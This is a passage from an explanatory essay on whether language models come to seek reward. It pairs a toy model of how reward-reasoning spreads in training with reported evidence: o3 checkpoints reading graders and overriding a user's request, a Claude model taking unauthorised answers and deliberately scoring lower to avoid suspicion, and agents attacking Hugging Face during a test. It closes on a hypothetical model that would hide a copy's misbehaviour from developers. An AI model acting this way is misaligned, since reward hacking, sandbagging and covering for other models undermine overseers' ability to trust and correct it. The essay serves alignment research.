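With one task, the increases of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on add up to 0.8, which raises p only from 1 percent to about 2 percent. By then local skill works as well as reasoning about reward, so the reasoning no longer brings any advantage.

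Now suppose the model trains on ten such tasks at once, and that a habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely between tasks while local skill doesn't carry over at all. Each round then raises the log-odds of that habit ten times as much, but local skill catches up no faster than before.

| Number of tasks | Total rise in log-odds | Final share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward |
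|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 5 | 4 | 36% |
| 10 | 8 | 97% |

If local skill also transferred between tasks, it would catch up sooner and extra tasks would matter less. The essay's equations are more complicated than this. In its simulations, the rarer the habit of reasoning about reward is at first, the more varied the training has to be before the habit wins. The habit can also win without an early advantage if it improves much faster than local skill.

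Nobody has validated the model, and the essay says its assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, the model assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help a learner that reasons about reward while doing it. The essay suggests training small language models in which researchers can set the initial advantage and measure how well each habit transfers. A reader pointed out that skills such as arithmetic are also useful on many tasks.

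The experiments so far loosely fit the toy model. Training on a narrow range of coding tasks produced cheating that hardly spread to writing, while o3's attention to graders grew over a large capabilities training run. But the models differed in size, amount of training and many other respects, and the researchers measured different things.

### Do models that cheat speak of reward?

One argument against the view that models seek reward is that models that cheat seldom mention wanting it. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that often planned in its written reasoning to cheat on coding tests. A monitor that searched this reasoning for signs that the model was thinking about its own training flagged only a few hundred samples over the whole run, and most were false alarms. The model seemed to aim for passing tests, which, like the pedal, are things in the world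 rather than the reward itself.

Newer evidence makes this hard to defend as a general claim, though it was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that checkpoints of o3 reasoned explicitly about reward, and that some often looked for the grading program and read it. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for an odd number, but a grader visible to the model rewarded even ones, and the model deliberately gave an even number. On tests they designed to measure reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

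Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied such reasoning more broadly. They call it metagaming, which means thinking about feedback or oversight outside the situation the model has been given. According to OpenAI, which published their work, metagaming became more common during part of o3's capabilities training, in games as well as in tests of alignment and capability. Khursheed and colleagues did not find a similar spread across unlike tasks for cheating itself.

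Thinking about a grader is still different from wanting its approval. For example, a student who asks what will be on the exam may still love the subject. A sceptical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes the metagaming researchers' statement that successful reward hacking "remained very low" over the same stretch of training. The researchers also accept that metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

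Metagaming also appears to be uncommon in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in only about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. According to a discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than its training checkpoints, probably because of the safety training in between. But further capabilities training made safety-trained models reason about reward more again, so safety training may have weakened the tendency or only hidden it.

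A model may also be aware of a grader without mentioning it, so its silence is weaker evidence of unawareness than it once seemed. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two of its models from 2026. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although it hadn't mentioned one and the prompt contained nothing about grading. When researchers altered the internal activity that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the hidden representation was helping it to score well.

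METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, also found behavioural evidence. In June 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In August it investigated agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and judged that they seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked. The agents may have wanted a high score, or needed to understand the scorer to finish what they took to be their task.

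### Other targets close to reward

A model that clearly cares about its training may still not have reward as its goal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that reward is only one of several simple goals close to what determines whether a way of thinking survives training and release. A model might want a high reward for the current task, or the strongest reinforcement for its current action. It might also want developers to keep using it, even if that meant getting less reward. Mallen calls all such models fitness-seekers.

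Suppose a model can earn 100 points with an answer that would look suspicious, or 95 with one that wouldn't. A model that pursues only reward for the current task would choose the first answer if it expected to keep the points, while one that is trying to stay in use would choose the second. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It may have been trying to stay in use, or only to get a score that would survive a check.

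The difference matters when developers try to remove the problem. A model that wants immediate reward may reveal itself by taking control of its score, and developers can then train against such behaviour. Mallen warns that this could leave them with a model that gives up reward now to keep its influence later. If developers asked each kind of model to monitor a copy of itself, the one that wants reward would probably report the copy's misbehaviour, because reporting earns reward, whereas the one that wants to stay in use might say nothing, since a report could lead developers to withdraw them both.
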